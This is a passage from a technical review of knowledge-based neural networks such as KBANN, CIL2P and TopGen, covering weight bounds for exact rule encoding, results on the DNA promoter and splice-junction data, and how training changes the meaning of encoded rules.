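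Towell and Shavlik saw a related problem at the outputs. Their networks start with confident outputs, right or wrong, and standard backpropagation changes these very little. They replaced the squared error with the cross-entropy error, which treats the outputs as probabilities and penalises confident mistakes heavily. This removes the factor a(1 − a) for a logistic output unit, but not for hidden units. Shavlik is also concerned that rule bases often produce deep networks. By what he calls folk wisdom, backpropagation works poorly in networks with many hidden layers because the error signal becomes too diffuse.

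A developer who needs an exact encoding has to check ω against the particular rules, rather than choose it by experimental performance alone as Towell and Shavlik did. Exactness and easy learning conflict less for definitional rules. Their weights are frozen, so a large ω doesn't hinder their own learning, but it still weakens the error signal that reaches any trainable units below.

### Automata and inputs of any length

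Depth becomes a much more serious problem when a network contains loops. FSKBANN, Maclin and Shavlik's extension of KBANN, builds such networks from finite-state rules, which Shavlik calls "state-dependent domain theories". At each step the network computes an output and its next state, then takes that state as an input at the following step. An input of a thousand symbols sends the state through the network a thousand times, so even a small loss per pass could destroy the state.

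Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out how large the weights must be to prevent this. A deterministic finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time. The current state and symbol determine the next state, and the machine accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. For example, a two-state automaton can check whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s. Each 1 switches it between "even" and "odd", and each 0 leaves the state unchanged.

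Their network has one logistic neuron for each state, plus one that signals acceptance. Each weight multiplies the product of a state neuron and an input neuron, so it has an effect only when the network is in that state and reads that symbol. All the programmed weights are H or −H, and every state neuron has a bias of −H/2 (Omlin and Giles add the bias instead of subtracting it). If the "even" neuron is at 1 and the next symbol is 1, the "odd" neuron receives H − H/2 and switches on, while the "even" neuron receives −H − H/2 and switches off.

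Omlin and Giles tested the idea on a random automaton with 100 states. They generated 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each and varied H from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.1. The network performed poorly at low values of H, improved sharply between 5 and 6, and made no errors above 6.3.

A test of that kind says nothing certain about longer strings, so they also gave a proof. Neurons that should be off still leak a little activation, and a neuron may receive leaks from several others. If n neurons each leak x, the worst case at the next step is

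f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(H(1 − 2nx)/2))

The leak starts at zero, and the network applies f to it repeatedly. If H is large enough, f has a fixed point close to 0, meaning a value x with f(x) = x. The leak rises towards that value and never exceeds it, however long the string is. If H is too small, this low fixed point does not exist, so the leak keeps growing until the "off" neurons are above ½ and the network no longer represents its state correctly. By a similar argument, the active neuron stays above a high fixed point.

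Their theorem states conditions on H and on these fixed points under which the internal states remain stable, and a corollary gives conditions under which the network and the automaton accept the same strings. In the basic version, n is the number of states, so large automata need large weights. A refined version replaces n with the largest number of states that move to the same state on the same symbol, because only those states can add unwanted input to it.

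This explains why Omlin and Giles, in *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that the necessary weight strength hardly changed across random automata with 10, 100 and 1,000 states. They attribute the result to the random automata being average cases, and they also constructed extreme automata for which the necessary strength grows with size.

An earlier construction by Frasconi and colleagues, which Omlin and Giles review, uses ordinary weights instead of products. Frasconi and colleagues find the weights by solving linear constraints that make the neurons behave as "and" and "or". For 100 states and two symbols, their construction needs at most 698 neurons and 21,594 weights, while Omlin and Giles's network needs 101 state neurons and at most 600 programmed weights. But Frasconi and colleagues placed the constructed network beside a separate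 one for learned rules and used a third to combine their outputs. Keeping the encoded rules apart from the learned ones is attractive for certification, although the combined output still depends on the third network.

### How large ω must be for rules

The fixed-point argument applies directly to KBANN. If a conjunction has n true antecedents that are rule units, each short of 1 by e, then the conjunction itself is short of 1 by

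1 / (1 + e^(ω(1 − 2ne)/2)), where the e before the exponent is the usual constant 2.718…

This is Omlin and Giles's function f, with ω in place of H and the shortfall in place of the leak. A disjunction of n false alternatives, each with leftover activation e, gives the same expression. The errors are no larger in the two remaining cases, because one false antecedent is enough to keep a conjunction off and one true alternative is enough to switch a disjunction on.

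It follows that if no unit has more than n antecedents that are themselves rule units, and ω is large enough for f to have a low fixed point, the encoding is exact at any depth. Omlin and Giles's formula for that threshold gives the following values:

| Rule units feeding one unit, at most | ω must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 11.5 |

KBANN's usual ω = 4 is exactly the boundary value for the easiest case, a chain of rules with one antecedent each. Activations along such a chain are 0.88, 0.82, 0.78, 0.76 and so on. They stay above ½ but approach it, so the values for true and false eventually become too close together to be useful.

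These values are sufficient for theories of any depth, so a shallow theory may work with smaller ones, as the promoter theory does. Only antecedents that are rule units affect how large ω must be. A promoter pattern with 17 letters doesn't require a larger ω because all 17 antecedents are facts. The result also assumes that facts are exactly 0 or 1, which numeric features may not satisfy. For the 12 kg box, the "10 to 20 kg" unit is at 0.54 instead of 1, and this error of 0.46 alone uses almost the whole allowance of one half.

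The first premise can therefore be met for yes-or-no facts and rules without cycles, by counting the antecedents and choosing ω from the formula so that the initial network computes the rules. The random numbers from step 7 also need some allowance. A level-1 unit in the promoter network has 57 active inputs. If every random number had size 0.01 and reduced the net input, the net input would fall by 0.58, and reductions of that size throughout level 1 would push the weakest accepted promoter below ½ at ω = 4. Real random numbers mostly cancel, but a claim that the network computes the rules exactly on every input has to account for the numbers actually drawn. Omlin and Giles prove a corresponding theorem for automata in which every unprogrammed weight is random within a range from −W to W. The theorem gives implicit limits on the size of W for a given H and network size.

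### Logic programs with feedback

KBANN forbids cycles among its rules. *The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system* (Garcez and Zaverucha, 1999) presents CIL2P, a method that starts from propositional logic programs instead. It represents a program with one hidden layer, however long the proofs are. Each input and output stands for a proposition, and each hidden unit for one rule.

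One pass through the network computes every conclusion that follows in a single step from the propositions currently true. Feeding the outputs back to the inputs allows the next step, so a longer chain of reasoning takes more passes instead of more layers. With the five example rules and C, D, S and T true, the first pass gives B and Y, the second adds Z, and the third adds A.

The proof that this works depends on a gap between true and false. Activations range from −1 to 1. A value above some number A counts as true, a value below −A counts as false, and no unit may end up in between. Let k be the largest number of antecedents in any rule or of rules for any one consequent, whichever is greater. The weakest total that a true rule can receive exceeds the strongest total that a false one can receive only if

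A > (k − 1) / (k + 1)

With the bias halfway between those two totals, a weight W is large enough to push every unit back out of the gap if

W ≥ 2 · ln((1 + A) / (1 − A)) / (k(A − 1) + A + 1)

Each pass restores the gap, so errors do not build up. For k = 5 and A = 0.9, the formula requires a weight of about 4.2. The range from −1 to 1 is twice as wide as KBANN's, so this corresponds to ω = 8.4, somewhat less than the 9.7 in the table. The weight can be smaller because the halfway setting of the bias allows for imperfect signals, whereas KBANN sets the bias as though every signal were exactly 0 or 1. Kansas State University (2000), in lecture slides on KBANN, gives a more flexible formula for the bias, Pω − φ for a conjunction and ω − φ for a disjunction. Setting φ to ω/2 yields the 1994 values, and other choices would lead to fewer lost deductions but more false ones, or the reverse.

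The book chapter *Theory Refinement in Neural Networks* describes the result of the repeated passes as the program's stable model, which is roughly a set of conclusions that the rules justify and that is consistent with everything the rules assume to be false. Not every program leads to a stable model. The rule `p :- not p` makes p alternate endlessly between true and false from one pass to the next, and no choice of weights can prevent this because the rule itself causes it. Guaranteeing exactness for programs with cycles therefore requires checking the program as well as the weights.

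Like KBANN, CIL2P starts from exact rules and then alters them by training on examples. In *A connectionist approach to abductive problems*, Gajda, Kups and Urbański use CIL2P to look for explanations. They translate a knowledge base into a network, train the network on an example that represents the fact to be explained, and translate the trained network back into a logic program.

### Other units, and compiled transformers

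All of these bounds address a problem created by the logistic function, which different units can avoid. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) replaces ordinary neurons with explicit "and" and "or" nodes, so that developers can encode expert knowledge before learning begins. The simplest fuzzy-logic "and" multiplies its inputs, which gives exactly 1 when all of them are 1 and exactly 0 when any of them is 0. The values therefore stay exact however many layers the network has, and developers don't need to choose ω. *Neural logic programs and neural nets* (2024) starts from logic instead, defining logic programs assembled from neurons and proving them equivalent to neural nets.

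*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns programs in RASP, a small language for operations on sequences, into weights for a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The compiler is meant to produce networks whose inner workings are known in advance, so that researchers can test interpretability methods against the right answer. One experiment used gradient descent to compress a compiled network, but still trained it to match the original program's behaviour. Tracr's compiled weights are final, unlike KBANN's, which are a starting point for learning from examples.

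## What the rules add to learning from examples

Towell and Shavlik tested the value of this starting point on two sets of DNA sequences, training networks on some of the sequences and testing them on the rest. The promoter set has 53 promoters and 53 other sequences. The rules reject all 106, so they are right half the time before training. The splice-junction set has 3,190 sequences of 60 nucleotides. About a quarter have an E/I boundary at the centre, another quarter have an I/E boundary there, and the rest have neither. The rules classify 61% correctly, mostly by labelling sequences "neither". They identify only 40% of the I/E boundaries and 3% of the E/I ones.

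### How they counted errors

Towell and Shavlik had too few promoters to set many aside for testing, so they used leave-one-out cross-validation. They trained a network on 105 sequences, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until every sequence had been tested. For splice junctions, they drew 1,000 sequences at random, split them into ten parts, and used each part once as the test set.

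The outcome also depends on the order of the examples and on the random starting weights. Every experiment was therefore run with eleven orderings and ten sets of starting weights, which meant training 11,660 networks for promoters alone. For each ordering, the outputs of the ten networks were averaged and the average was compared with 0.5. A promoter sequence counted as an error only if it was misclassified in most of the eleven orderings.

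This way of counting is lenient, and Towell and Shavlik acknowledge that it always lowers the number of errors. Most programs classified one or two more sequences correctly under it, while the error rate of Cobweb, a program that sorts examples into a hierarchy of categories, fell by more than half. The method is reasonable for comparing programs, since all of them benefit. But the KBANN figure it produces describes the combined answer of 110 networks, so a developer seeking approval for a single network cannot claim it. The repetitions also average out chance differences in training without adding new DNA, so all the promoter results rest on the same 106 sequences.

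Scored this way, KBANN made fewer errors on both tasks than six programs that learn from examples alone: standard backpropagation, the decision-tree program ID3, nearest neighbour, PEBLS (a refinement of nearest neighbour), the Perceptron and Cobweb. The differences were statistically significant at the 99.5% level, except those with backpropagation and PEBLS on splice junctions, where KBANN was only marginally better. The developers of PEBLS had reported just four errors on the promoter data, but Towell and Shavlik could not reproduce that result with their own version of the program.

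### A large gain with few examples, a small loss with many

Rules should help most when examples are scarce. To check this, Towell and Shavlik set aside about a quarter of each data set for testing and trained on increasingly large portions of the rest, this time reporting simple average error rates. With small training sets, KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than standard backpropagation's on both tasks.

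On promoters, KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of the error rate it reached with all 80. Backpropagation needed more than 50 to get similarly close to its own best result, and with all 80 its error rate was still about four points higher than KBANN's. On splice junctions, KBANN needed roughly a third as many examples as backpropagation to approach its final error rate, but with the largest training set that rate was two points higher than backpropagation's.

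An earlier experiment on the same splice-junction data had the same outcome. Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik, in *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*, averaged results over 20 random divisions of the data. With 100 or fewer training examples, KBANN made less than half as many errors as a standard network, but with the most data its error rate was 6.4%, compared with 5.5% for the standard network. All the differences were statistically significant.

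Towell and Shavlik suggest two reasons for the reversal. The splice-junction theory has few intermediate conclusions, so it gives the network little more than a weighted sum of the letters. The rules may also keep the network close to the experts' solution when plenty of data would otherwise lead it to a better one. The size of the networks may matter too. In the experiment by Noordewier and colleagues, 31 of the KBANN network's hidden units came from definitional rules and had frozen weights, so training could adjust only the other 12, compared with all 24 in the standard network.

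The ranking can depend on the counting method. At 900 training examples, KBANN is 1.2 points worse than backpropagation by simple averages but slightly better by the lenient count. The safest conclusion for splice junctions is that the rules made little difference when there was plenty of data.

### Other programs that revise rules

Other programs besides KBANN combine a faulty theory with examples. EITHER, a program by Dirk Ourston and Raymond Mooney, finds the examples that the rules misclassify, traces each failure to a part of the theory, and uses ID3 to work out a small correction. Labyrinth-k turns the rules into the kind of category hierarchy that Cobweb might have built, then revises it with a Cobweb-like learner. Both work on the rules themselves, so a person can read the revised theory when learning ends.

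On promoters, KBANN's accuracy was consistently at least five percentage points higher than either of the other two programs'. The comparison used 26 test sequences, up to 80 training sequences and five repetitions, and the developers of the other two programs supplied their own results. A third program, FOCL, could not use the promoter theory until someone modified the theory, because the original classifies every sequence the same way. With 80 training examples, FOCL's error rate was then 14.2%, compared with 7.5% for KBANN.

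Part of KBANN's lead over EITHER and Labyrinth-k comes from backpropagation, which beat their learners, ID3 and Cobweb, on these data even without rules. Towell and Shavlik therefore also measured the percentage by which each program reduced its own learner's error rate. KBANN's reduction was the largest, so it also made better use of the rules.

For certification, KBANN's five-point lead in accuracy over EITHER has to be weighed against its need for rule extraction, since EITHER already produces a set of rules.

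### Separating the layout from the weights

The rules give a KBANN network two things that a standard network lacks: a particular arrangement of units, and starting weights that favour particular inputs. Towell and Shavlik ran two experiments on promoters to find out whether the arrangement or the starting weights produce the gain.

In the first, they copied each KBANN network and replaced the rule-derived weights and biases with random values within 0.5 of zero. The copy kept the units and links but lost the content of the rules. Over 110 repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, these "structure-only" networks made more errors than KBANN and took longer to train. They also did slightly worse than a standard network with one hidden layer, though that difference was not statistically significant.

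The layout alone was therefore of no use. Step 6 of the translation links every input to every unit at level 1, so without the weights, hardly anything marks one of those units as the detector for `TTGAC`. The layout mostly preserves just the number of units at each level. The structure-only network also had more layers than the standard one, which made it harder to train with the methods of the time. Modern training methods might narrow the gap, but they would not restore the information that the weights held.

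The second experiment concerned the choice of inputs. Towell and Shavlik could not find a way to test the starting weights directly, so they built standard one-layer networks whose hidden units were linked only to the inputs used in the rules. This left about a quarter of the usual links. They then restored the missing links at random, 5% at a time, and trained a network at each stage.

When the networks had only the inputs that the rules mention, they did worse than both KBANN and a fully connected standard network, so the rules must leave out something useful. Restoring 5% of the missing links was enough to beat the standard network. If these networks had the 23 hidden units that Towell and Shavlik normally used for promoters, that 5% would give about 70% of the inputs the rules don't mention at least one link. Performance peaked with 15% restored but was still significantly worse than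 KBANN's.

Knowing which inputs matter thus accounts for some of the gain. Towell and Shavlik conclude by elimination that the rest probably comes from combining layout and weights, because the network needs both to start with ready-made intermediate conclusions such as "contact". No experiment tested this by removing only the intermediate conclusions.

Later results cast some doubt on how much the intermediate conclusions contribute. Al Iqbal (2010), in *Empirical learning aided by weak domain knowledge in the form of feature importance*, used the DNA rules only to rate each input. Inputs that appear in many rules scored up to 0.9, and inputs that appear in none scored 0.3. The ratings influenced the starting weights and learning rates of the first layer in an otherwise ordinary network. Al Iqbal used ten-fold cross-validation on a larger promoter set and on about a third of the splice-junction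 data, with these accuracies:

| Method | Promoters (936 sequences) | Splice junctions (1,007 sequences) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard backpropagation | 93.45% | 93.23% |
| KBANN | 93.70% | 93.68% |
| Network with rated inputs | 94.97% | 94.83% |

KBANN beat backpropagation by about two sequences on the larger promoter set. The network given only the list of important inputs, with no units for intermediate conclusions, did better than KBANN on both tasks. So with hundreds of training examples, the full theory added almost nothing beyond what a list of important inputs could provide. Al Iqbal also shows KBANN ahead when trained on the smallest splice-junction sets, but copied that KBANN curve from an earlier experiment.

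### How good the promoter rules already were

Ortega's *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory* showed that a very simple change makes the promoter theory accurate without any learning. Ortega dropped the requirement for conformation, which has weak biological support, and treated each remaining pattern as an M-of-N rule that tolerates a fixed number of wrong letters.

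| Wrong letters allowed per pattern | Promoters missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 0 | 53.8% |
| 1 | 28 | 0 | 73.6% |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 93.4% |
| 3 | 0 | 16 | 84.9% |
| 4 | 0 | 44 | 58.5% |

In a KBANN network, allowing two wrong letters in `TTGAC` would only require lowering one unit's bias from 18 to 10. So the biologists had picked the right letters but had been too strict about how many must match. Ortega also tried all 388,800 ways of setting how many letters must match in each pattern. The best twelve settings classified 103 of the 106 sequences correctly, and the average accuracy across all settings was 76.5%.

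The figures in the table come from the same sequences used to find the best number, so they aren't directly comparable with KBANN's test results. For a fairer comparison, Ortega had a program choose the number from training examples and then tested it on 21 other sequences. Its accuracy averaged 88.7% with 10 training examples and 92.5% with 85. KBANN also reached 92.5% with 80 examples (an error rate of 7.5%), though on different divisions of the data. Ortega's program may have been helped by the decision to drop conformation, which was based partly on earlier experiments with these sequences.

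Even so, adjusting one number in a readable set of rules seems to achieve about as much on this task as training a network with 3,000 links. Much of KBANN's advantage over EITHER may therefore come from the kind of rule each can represent. A unit with a bias can easily express "at least three of these five letters", but EITHER had no such rules until its developers added them later. Ortega puts the accuracy of the better rule-revising programs at around 93%.

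### Training from faulty rules

An expert's theory can contain errors that loosening a threshold won't fix, so Towell and Shavlik deliberately damaged the promoter rules, increasing the damage in steps and repeating each series four times. They then trained networks built from the damaged rules and compared them with a standard network without rules.

| Error introduced | Result after training |
|---|---|
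| Irrelevant antecedent added | Little effect; still better than the standard network with one false antecedent for every two original ones |
| Antecedent dropped | More harmful than adding one, less harmful than inverting one |
| Antecedent inverted ("A" becomes "not A", or the reverse) | Most harmful; worse than the standard network once 30% were inverted |
| Whole rule deleted | Still better than the standard network with up to 10% deleted |
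| Random rule added | Little effect |

Some of these results are weaker evidence than they seem. The theory has only fourteen rules, so deleting 10% of them removes only about one. The random rules had four antecedents on average, and a rule that requires four specific letters matches only one random sequence in 256. Towell and Shavlik point out that many of the added rules probably never matched a training or test sequence. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training can compensate for a false rule that applies often.

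Training can correct an extra antecedent more easily than an inverted one. An extra antecedent makes a rule too strict, as the original promoter rules already were, and training can fix this by weakening one link or lowering one bias. An inverted antecedent changes a link's weight from 4 to −4, so a feature that should count in favour of the conclusion counts against it. Towell and Shavlik therefore advise including a condition that might be useful, but leaving a rule out rather than stating something false. They did not know this when their colleague wrote the theories, so the rules were not made too strict in order to favour KBANN.

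Tolerance of faulty rules helps when the goal is a good classifier, but it complicates certification. If a network can beat the standard one after starting from rules in which a third of the antecedents are spurious, its good test results are not evidence that the rules were correct. An engineer who plans to base a safety argument on the rules has to check them separately.

### KBANN with modern tools

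*An Empirical Study on the Robustness of Knowledge Injection Techniques* (Rafanelli, Magnini and colleagues, 2024) compared KBANN with two newer methods using PSyKI, a software library for putting rules into networks. KINS extends an ordinary network with modules that imitate the rules, and training can change those modules along with everything else. KILL leaves the network's layout unchanged and, during training, penalizes outputs that conflict with the rules. The researchers tested the methods on splice junctions, breast-cancer diagnosis and census incomes, repeating every setting 30 times. They wrote their own rules for the last two tasks because no published ones existed.

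One series of experiments tested KBANN with up to 95% of the training examples removed. KBANN held up better than a plain network on the breast-cancer and census data. On splice junctions, its accuracy fell rapidly once 60% of the examples were gone, which left about 850 of the original 2,127.

That is the opposite of the 1990s result, when KBANN did best on small training sets. Rafanelli and colleagues blame the splice-junction rules, which they consider good for only one of the three classes. But the earlier experiments used the same rules (the new study added one that defines "neither"), so the rules cannot be the whole explanation. The implementation may also differ. Rafanelli and colleagues describe KBANN as keeping its injected knowledge "intact", whereas Towell and Shavlik let training revise every rule that is not definitional. If training changes the rules less in the newer version,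 a small sample would do less to correct them.

Another series of experiments supports the same conclusion. The researchers replaced a growing share of the splice-junction labels with wrong ones. With 90% of the labels changed, the other networks dropped to about 20% accuracy, while KBANN stayed near 70%. At that level, an example keeps its correct label only 10% of the time and gets each of the two wrong labels 45% of the time, so a network that learned faithfully from these examples would do worse than guessing. KBANN's score is not far above the 61% that the rules achieve without training, so it probably stayed accurate because the examples changed it very little.

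It is thus hard to build a network that resists bad labels but still learns readily from good ones. When the researchers instead added random noise to the input features, KBANN did not differ significantly from the plain network on any of the three tasks. Together with Al Iqbal's figures, these results suggest that rules do help, but that the gain depends on the task, the amount of data and the implementation.

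### What test accuracy leaves open

Even if a KBANN network had made no errors on the 106 promoter sequences, and those sequences were a fair random sample, the result would still be statistically compatible with a true error rate of almost 3%.

In *Learning to Recognize Promoter Sequences in E. Coli*, Norton (1994) calls the usual version of the promoter task critically flawed. The promoters came from a compilation in which biologists had processed the sequences to fit the consensus sequence, an idealised pattern that only roughly describes real promoters. Norton argues that a program trained on these data may learn the consensus sequence but does not learn to recognise promoters. Testing on held-out sequences cannot reveal this problem, because they went through the same processing.

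Average accuracy also doesn't show which cases a network gets wrong. If one placement in a thousand involves a heavy box and a fragile table, a network that gets this case wrong every time can still be 99.9% accurate. An expert may have written a rule for that case, and a small change to the weights could disable the rule while barely changing the test score.

Building rules into a network does not guarantee that it will still follow them after training. In the promoter experiments, KBANN's original rules reject all 53 promoters, so the trained network departs from the rules whenever it recognises a promoter. Its error rate was 7.5% on equal numbers of promoters and other sequences. Even if all its errors were missed promoters, it must have accepted at least 85% of the promoters, so it could not have become that accurate while following the original rules. For KBANN, this contradicts the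 argument by Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, that putting rules into a network reduces the need for explanations because it gives people confidence that the network will "consistently adhere to the injected knowledge".

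## What training does to the encoded rules

A trained promoter network has to break its original rules, but that alone does not violate the second premise, which requires only that the unit labelled "fragile" still tracks fragility. Training can change a rule unit's logic, make the unit depend on inputs that were not in the original rule, or make the unit represent a different concept while the output stays accurate.

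### How a rule unit can change

KBANN translates `A :- B, C, D` into a unit with three links of weight 4 and a bias of 10. Training could then lower the bias to 6 without changing the weights.

| Antecedents true | Activation, bias 10 | Activation, bias 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.00005 | 0.002 |

Any two antecedents are now enough, so the rule has become "at least 2 of B, C and D", but the unit is still called A. Suppose A means "the table is fragile". If tables with any two of the three features do break, the unit now tracks fragility better than before. The promoter rules needed this kind of loosening. If many tables with two of the features are sturdy, the label is wrong. You can't tell from the weights which case is true.

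KBANN adds links with weight 0, and training can change them so that a unit depends on inputs outside its rule. In the promoter network, the unit for `TTGAC` has links from all 57 positions, but its rule uses only five. Suppose training leaves the five rule weights at 4 and the bias at 18, but on some sequence each of the other 52 letters contributes 0.2. Together they add 10.4, so two of the five rule letters are enough to activate the unit. If each contributes 0.35, they add 18.2, and the unit activates with none of the rule's letters present. An engineer who inspected only the large weights would miss this, because those weights still match the original rule.

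Training can also shift part of one unit's function to another. The minus-35 and minus-10 units both feed the contact unit through links of weight 4, and both have links from every pattern unit at level 1. Training can therefore send some of the evidence for minus-10 through the unit labelled minus-35. The contact unit can still receive much the same total, so the network's answers need not change, but the unit labelled minus-35 no longer depends on the minus-35 region alone. A complete swap is less likely because training starts from the intended arrangement and moves in small steps.

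The promoter data record only whether each sequence is a promoter, so neither backpropagation nor a test of the network's accuracy checks whether the minus-35 unit correctly detects the minus-35 region.

KBANN's developers nevertheless relied on the labels. In *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1991), Towell, Craven and Shavlik assume that training "does not significantly shift the meaning" of a network's units, because they want to label the rules they extract with the experts' names. They say that observation of trained networks suggests the assumption is valid, but give no measurements. They also call a trained knowledge-based network "black-boxish", and Towell and Shavlik write that neural networks in general are often "very difficult to interpret" after training. If so, casual observation seems unlikely to settle what the units mean. Towell and colleagues were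 working on an algorithm that would periodically round every weight to one of a few fixed values, to keep the rules readable throughout training.

### Confident mistakes and cross-entropy

How far the rules move depends partly on how training measures error. Suppose the promoter unit in an untrained KBANN network receives nothing from its two antecedents on a sequence that is in fact a promoter. Its net input is 6 below its bias, so its activation a is 0.0025, while the desired activation d is 1. With the squared error, the correction signal at the output is

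δ = (a − d) · a · (1 − a) ≈ −0.0025

The output could hardly be more wrong, but the signal is tiny. Rumelhart and his colleagues considered this behaviour desirable in ordinary networks, since it makes them resistant to noise. In a network that starts from faulty rules, it protects the faults. Towell and Shavlik therefore used the cross-entropy error:

Error = −Σᵢ [(1 − dᵢ) log₂(1 − aᵢ) + dᵢ log₂ aᵢ]

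Cross-entropy gives δ = a − d, apart from a constant factor due to the base-2 logarithm. For the missed promoter, δ is about −1, roughly 400 times larger in magnitude than before. In their experience, cross-entropy shortened training time and improved accuracy on new examples.

Training changes the rules most where they conflict most sharply with an example. This is useful if the rule is wrong, but a mislabeled example changes a correct rule just as strongly.

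Links that encode rules start with a weight of 4 and added links start near 0, so at first almost all of the backpropagated error passes through units that already represent concepts in the rules. The existing rules are therefore the first to change, even if the real fault is a missing rule.

### A penalty for leaving the rules

Towell and Shavlik also tried adding a term to the error that penalises distance from the starting weights:

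penalty = λ Σᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)² / (1 + (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²)

Here wᵢ is a weight's current value, wᵢ⁰ is its initial value, and λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to fitting the examples. According to Towell and Shavlik, the penalty's main effect is to make trained networks easier to interpret. They did not use it in the experiments in their 1994 paper, because interpretation was outside the paper's scope. KBANN's published accuracy was therefore measured on networks that training could move away from their rules without penalty, except where a rule was definitional.

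The fraction levels off as a weight moves further from its starting value. Moving a weight from 4 to 5 adds a penalty of 0.5λ. Moving it to 0, which deletes the antecedent, adds 0.94λ, and moving it to −4, which reverses the antecedent, adds 0.98λ. The penalty therefore discourages many small changes but barely increases once training has largely abandoned an antecedent. This helps a reader, who can follow a few large revisions more easily than hundreds of slight ones.

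But the distance the weights move is a poor measure of how much a rule's meaning changes. If training raises A's three weights from 4 to 5.5 and leaves the bias at 10, any two antecedents are enough to activate the unit, and the penalty is about 2.1λ. If training doubles the three weights to 8 and the bias to 20, the unit still requires all three antecedents, as the expert wrote, yet the penalty is higher, at least 2.8λ. A developer could use the penalty to reduce drift, but a low value would not prove that the units had kept their meaning.

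### Missing rules and TopGen

Training cannot add units for new rules. Opitz and Shavlik (1993) therefore warn in *Heuristically Expanding Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* that when a theory lacks rules, training can corrupt the original ones, "even those that were initially correct".

Suppose the experts behind the five-rule example forgot a third way to prove B, `B :- S, X`, and the user added no extra hidden units. The unit B′, which stands for "C and D", already has links of weight 0 from S and X. Training can raise both weights to 4, so that S and X together activate B′. But with a bias of 6, this turns the correct rule "C and D" into "any two of C, D, S and X", which includes pairs that no rule justifies, such as C and S. Other weights would not help, for the same reason that KBANN has to give each alternative its own unit in step 1.

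More data does not solve the problem. In *Connectionist Theory Refinement*, Opitz and Shavlik started the original KBANN network with a small theory that had two rules for an intermediate conclusion, then added a third rule to the concept it had to learn. The network could not learn the concept completely, even when trained on every possible example.

One remedy is to add hidden units by hand. For splice junctions, Towell and colleagues added units that each took input from only 20 neighbouring nucleotides and fed only one output. These units improved accuracy but had no labels to begin with. The signs of their weights were also arbitrary, because a unit could learn to detect either a pattern or its absence, and the link to the output would compensate. An engineer cannot tell what such a unit represents just from its position in the network.

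Opitz and Shavlik's TopGen decides automatically where to add units. It first trains the KBANN network, then treats every unit as either on or off. For each misclassified example, it checks whether switching a given unit the other way would correct the answer, and counts these cases separately for units that were wrongly off and wrongly on. It adds units where the counts are highest:

| Existing unit | Too often off | Too often on |
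|---|---|---|
| "or" | add an alternative below it | require a new condition alongside it, through a new "and" unit |
| "and" | offer an alternative to it, through a new "or" unit | add an antecedent below it |

The new alternatives and conditions are hidden units with links from all the inputs. TopGen trains each enlarged network, puts it in a queue, and continues with whichever network does best on a validation set. In the example above, it could give B a separate unit for "S and X", so that B′ could remain "C and D".

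TopGen also discourages large changes to the old weights. Middle East Technical University's *Analysis of Aging-Wearing for Military Vehicles by Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2003) explains that TopGen lowers the learning rate of existing weights each time it adds units, and uses a penalty to pull weights from the domain theory back towards their initial values. According to the report, training could still wipe out the original theory, especially when the examples cover only part of it. This is a problem for safety work, where examples of the dangerous cases are usually the hardest to collect.

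The journal version of the work, *Dynamically adding symbolically meaningful nodes to knowledge-based neural networks* (1995), reports statistically significant improvements over KBANN on four real-world problems and an artificial chess problem. A later comparison suggests that the gains can be modest. Opitz and Shavlik found that TopGen stopped improving after trying 10 to 30 networks, so they developed REGENT, which also recombines parts of different networks. They tested both on three DNA tasks, including finding the sites where a ribosome, the cell's protein-building machinery, attaches:

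| Task | Hidden units: KBANN / TopGen / REGENT | REGENT's error relative to KBANN's | REGENT's error relative to TopGen's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribosome-binding sites | 18 / 42 / 70 | 12% lower | 10% lower |
| Splice junctions | 21 / 28 / 32 | 22% lower | 17% lower |
| Promoters | 31 / 40 / 75 | 33% lower | 21% lower |

These percentages imply that TopGen alone reduced KBANN's error by only about 2%, 6% and 15%. The larger networks are also harder to read. Opitz and Shavlik inspected samples of REGENT's networks and found that large portions were unused or duplicated other groups of units.

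Lower error is only indirect evidence that the original rules survived. When REGENT recombines two networks, it is designed to keep strongly linked units together so as not to split a rule. When Opitz and Shavlik divided the units at random instead, the error rate rose by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A network can evidently lose much of its rule structure, retrain, and do almost as well. TopGen can't show that units kept their meanings either, because according to the Middle East Technical University report it relies on the assumption, as rule extraction does, that training does not significantly change what a unit means.

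### Right answers from wrong concepts

Recent work on neuro-symbolic models studies the change of concept more directly. In these models, a neural network recognises concepts in an input such as a photograph, and logical rules then derive the answer from those concepts. The concepts can be wrong even when the rules are complete, correct and fixed. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where a model gives accurate answers that comply with the rules while "grounding concepts incorrectly", which means attaching them to the wrong things in the world.

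The paper's example is a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A model that systematically confuses the two still chooses the right action. Even a training set with every combination of pedestrians, red lights and green lights would not expose the mistake, because the correct model and the confused one choose the same action in every case. The mistake matters when someone uses the model's pedestrian concept for anything else, such as sounding a warning when a pedestrian is ahead.

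*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) describes a small experiment in which DeepProbLog, a system that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, was trained to recognise three bits and compute their exclusive-or, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The system received the rule and the correct answers but not the values of the individual bits. It learned concepts that were consistent with the rule but did not match the true bits.

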